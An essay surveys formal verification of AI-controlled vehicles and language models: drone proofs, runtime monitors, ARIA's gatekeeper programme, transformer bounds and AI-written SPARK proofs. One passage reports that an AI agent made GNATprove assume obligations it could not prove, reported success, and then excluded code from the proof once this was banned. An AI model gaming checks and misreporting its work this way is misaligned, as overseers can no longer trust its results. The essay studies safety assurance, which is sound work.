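The flight has 1,200 steps. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the formula allows a 0.12% chance of entering the airspace, 1,200 times the permitted figure. To meet the specification, ε must be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the zero-failure formula, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3.6 billion independent one-second measurements of wind and position error, or 114 years of data. Because gusts last longer than a second, consecutive measurements are not independent, so even more data is needed.

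The proof moves the statistical problem from the network to the wind and the navigation signal. This is still useful because a thousand measuring stations could collect 114 years of wind data in six weeks, every drone operator in the area could use the results, and nobody would have to repeat the measurements after retraining a network.

### Does the model match the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that such guarantees will remain unattainable for physical systems in the near term, because proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its onboard software would not fail because of programming errors, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes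 roughly 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

Dickson also considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products cannot harm anyone. He thinks the proof would require simulating a human body for years, whereas in 2022 researchers could simulate a minimal cell for only 20 minutes. According to a comment published with Dickson's essay, however, Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The drone example supports this reply, because its world model includes only a limit on the wind, which is much easier to establish than a forecast.

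Human behaviour is harder to limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to cover them all. This avoids having to predict what each person will do, but somebody has to choose the set, which involves the same trade-off as the RSS limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but doing so does not make them more accurate. They further argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model could exist inside the AI in a form people cannot read, and they acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy may conflict.

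### Sensors, omissions and the machine itself

If someone jams the drone's navigation signal and shifts its reading by 50 metres, the drone can fly into the stadium while still obeying its rule. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues find the same weakness in a published specification for an unmanned aircraft (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). The specification includes conditions such as the horizontal distance to the intruder being more than 250, and it assumes that the perception system reports this distance correctly.

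Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the vehicle monitor the assumptions in its world model and switch to a backup when those assumptions fail. They also propose sensors that detect tampering. Neither measure helps if a camera that nobody has tampered with fails to detect a pedestrian.

The specification can also leave out something important. The drone's rule does not stop it from crashing into the crowd queuing outside the stadium. Adding "cause no harm" would cover this, but someone would have to define harm. Engineers often substitute something measurable, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system that optimises strongly for the measure may satisfy it without achieving the goal behind it. For vehicles, they mainly propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the network, as RSS does. They add that AI could suggest missing requirements and find cases where two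 versions of a specification disagree.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so he expects proofs about physical systems to require intensive, continuous inspection. This problem is serious for a chatbot on a distant server but less so for aircraft and cars, which inspectors could examine if they had access to the software and hardware designs.

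### Statistical guarantees and proofs together

Bensalem and colleagues consider deterministic guarantees infeasible for learned systems in an uncertain environment. They would accept a statement of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ the chance that the bound is wrong. They do not expect a neural network to reach this standard alone, because its failures are too easy to find, so they add a runtime monitor.

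The monitor groups the network's recorded decisions by the similarity of the inputs or of the network's learned features, then draws a box around each group. Some boxes contain correct decisions and others contain mistakes. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls into a box of correct ones and rejects it if it falls into a box of mistakes. A monitor could be safe by rejecting everything, so Bensalem and colleagues want to know both how often the verdict in each box is wrong and how often new inputs fall into any box. They leave the mathematics of combining the two for later work.

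A simple way to combine them is expensive. Suppose there are 100 boxes of correct decisions, and 1,000 new test inputs in each produce no errors. For all 100 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of 99.95%, which gives an error rate below

ln(2,000)/1,000 ≈ 0.76%

Pooling the 100,000 inputs would give a bound of 0.003%, about 250 times lower, but wouldn't show which boxes are safe. The test inputs also have to be new, because the decisions used to draw a box of correct decisions were chosen for being correct, so they provide little evidence about the box's error rate.

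Statistics and proof are easier to combine in the drone example. The proof covers every wind and position error within the limits, and measurements bound the chance of exceeding those limits. If that chance is at most one in a million per flight, so is the chance of entering the stadium's airspace. Bensalem and colleagues propose something similar for perception, with a system-level formula that would include statements such as "there is a pedestrian", each with its own error rate and confidence. They warn that a network's average error rate is sufficient only if its failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere. Rain, for example, can blind a camera and lengthen the braking distance at the same time, so the formula would need an error rate for the current image.

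*Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a 2025 workshop, treats this combination as an open problem. It notes that probabilistic guarantees are difficult to integrate into systems that contain both AI and conventional software, and calls for a specification language that can express both absolute and statistical requirements. It also warns that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. An automated car that brakes hard for every possible pedestrian could cause rear-end collisions.

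### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to build the framework since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first directed by Dalrymple. The original aim was to let powerful AI work in critical settings only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a world model and a specification. Nine teams began work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which were to define common languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates.

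In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI to use these tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes.

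Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She says the programme now concentrates on tools that let many AI agents write formally verified software, with cybersecurity as their first use. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

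Aviation has a precedent for this. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That result concerned hacking and did not show that the helicopter would fly safely.

The clearest output on ARIA's programme page comes from a team working on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA does not report a car or drone with a complete guarantee. It changed its priorities before testing the framework on a vehicle, so the change does not show that the framework is unworkable. Ammann still lists robots, car controllers and aircraft among possible later applications, but the programme ends in late 2027.

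### Large transformers

A method for all learned systems would have to cover transformers, which were hard to verify even with two or three layers. Their central operation, attention, gives every part of the input a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and calculates a weighted average.

Suppose an image has two parts with values 0 and 1, and both scores, z₁ and z₂, can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The average is

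e^(z₂)/(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator of the fraction separately and gives an upper bound of 3.7, although an average of 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The true maximum is 0.88, at z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1. In general, such an average moves in only one direction as one score increases, so its extremes occur where every score is at one end of its range. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) proposes optimising the softmax step exactly to get tight bounds for transformers.

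Large models also need more memory than one processor has. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses two techniques from large language model training to divide the weights and calculations among several processors. Larger networks can then fit in memory, but the bounds still get looser with every layer.

Language models are also difficult to verify because they have an enormous number of possible inputs and outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten fragments. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses a logic for statements such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within ten steps is below 1%". A checker could follow only the five likeliest fragments at each step, which would leave about 10 million texts. But if those five had a combined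 probability of 90% at each step, the model's output would be among these texts only about 35% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks bounds on the probability of unsafe output instead of absolute proofs.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) matches types of transformer to simpler mathematical machines whose abilities are well understood. A theorem about such a machine could then apply to a whole class of models, whatever their weights. It would show what a design can or cannot compute, but a particular model may still give a wrong answer even if its design can compute the right one.

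These methods matter for vehicles because developers are considering using language models to explain a car's behaviour to its passengers, and some proposed systems use a vision-language model to judge road conditions. The workshop participants concluded that strong formal bounds for large language models are hard to achieve in practice. Even with better verifiers, engineers would have to write the requirement, and "never give harmful advice" is no easier to formalise than "recognise pedestrians".

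### When AI writes the proofs

Proof used to take a lot of work because specialists had to guide it by hand. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, shows how quickly this is changing. He had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for formal proof. GNATprove, a conventional proving tool, checked their work and reported what it could not prove, and the agents revised it until nothing was left unproved. Philipp gave directions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

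GNATprove established 49,280 proof obligations, small statements such as "this index never falls outside the list", across the collection's nearly 78,000 lines of code. A person wrote one module, which has 5,039 of the obligations. For most modules, the proofs rule out only run-time errors, such as numeric overflow or reading memory before setting it, and do not show that the program computes the right result.

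Philipp spent about six hours supervising work on an encryption program called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof, which is about forty times as long. Counting the time spent on review and on preparing instructions for the agents reduces the saving to about twentyfold. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

Some of the verified programs were wrong. The FrodoKEM program packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for its smallest setting. It passed every proof and the standard tests for that setting, but tests at larger settings exposed the mistake. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof and the opening exchange with another computer succeeded, but the first encrypted message failed. GNATprove could not detect the swap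 because the specification did not include the correct order.

An agent also cheated by telling GNATprove to assume some obligations it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead. Dalrymple expects a trusted proof checker to be much harder for an AI to trick than ordinary tests. It probably is, but the checker must also report every assumption and every part of the program left out, and someone has to read that report.

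For vehicles, proofs that are easy to produce are most useful where the requirement is short and exact, as with flight software, runtime monitors and backup controllers. They may also make it practical to replace some networks with verified code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a program that extracted a learned method of adding numbers from a neural network and rewrote it as ordinary code, which a verifier then proved correct. The speaker calls it a toy example. The same approach might work for a small steering controller, but a pedestrian detector may not contain a compact program to extract.

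Dickson expected AI to help with proving but much less with modelling the world and writing specifications. Philipp's mistakes fit that expectation because they were in the requirements, not the proofs. Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. Part of ARIA's programme is developing ways for people to review these.

In the drone example, if an AI agent left the navigation error out of the world model, a margin of 3 metres instead of 5 would be enough for a valid proof. The real drone could then enter the stadium's airspace by up to 2 metres. A flight test would reveal the mistake only if the wind and the navigation error combined badly that day, but an engineer who read the two lines of the world model could notice the missing term at once.
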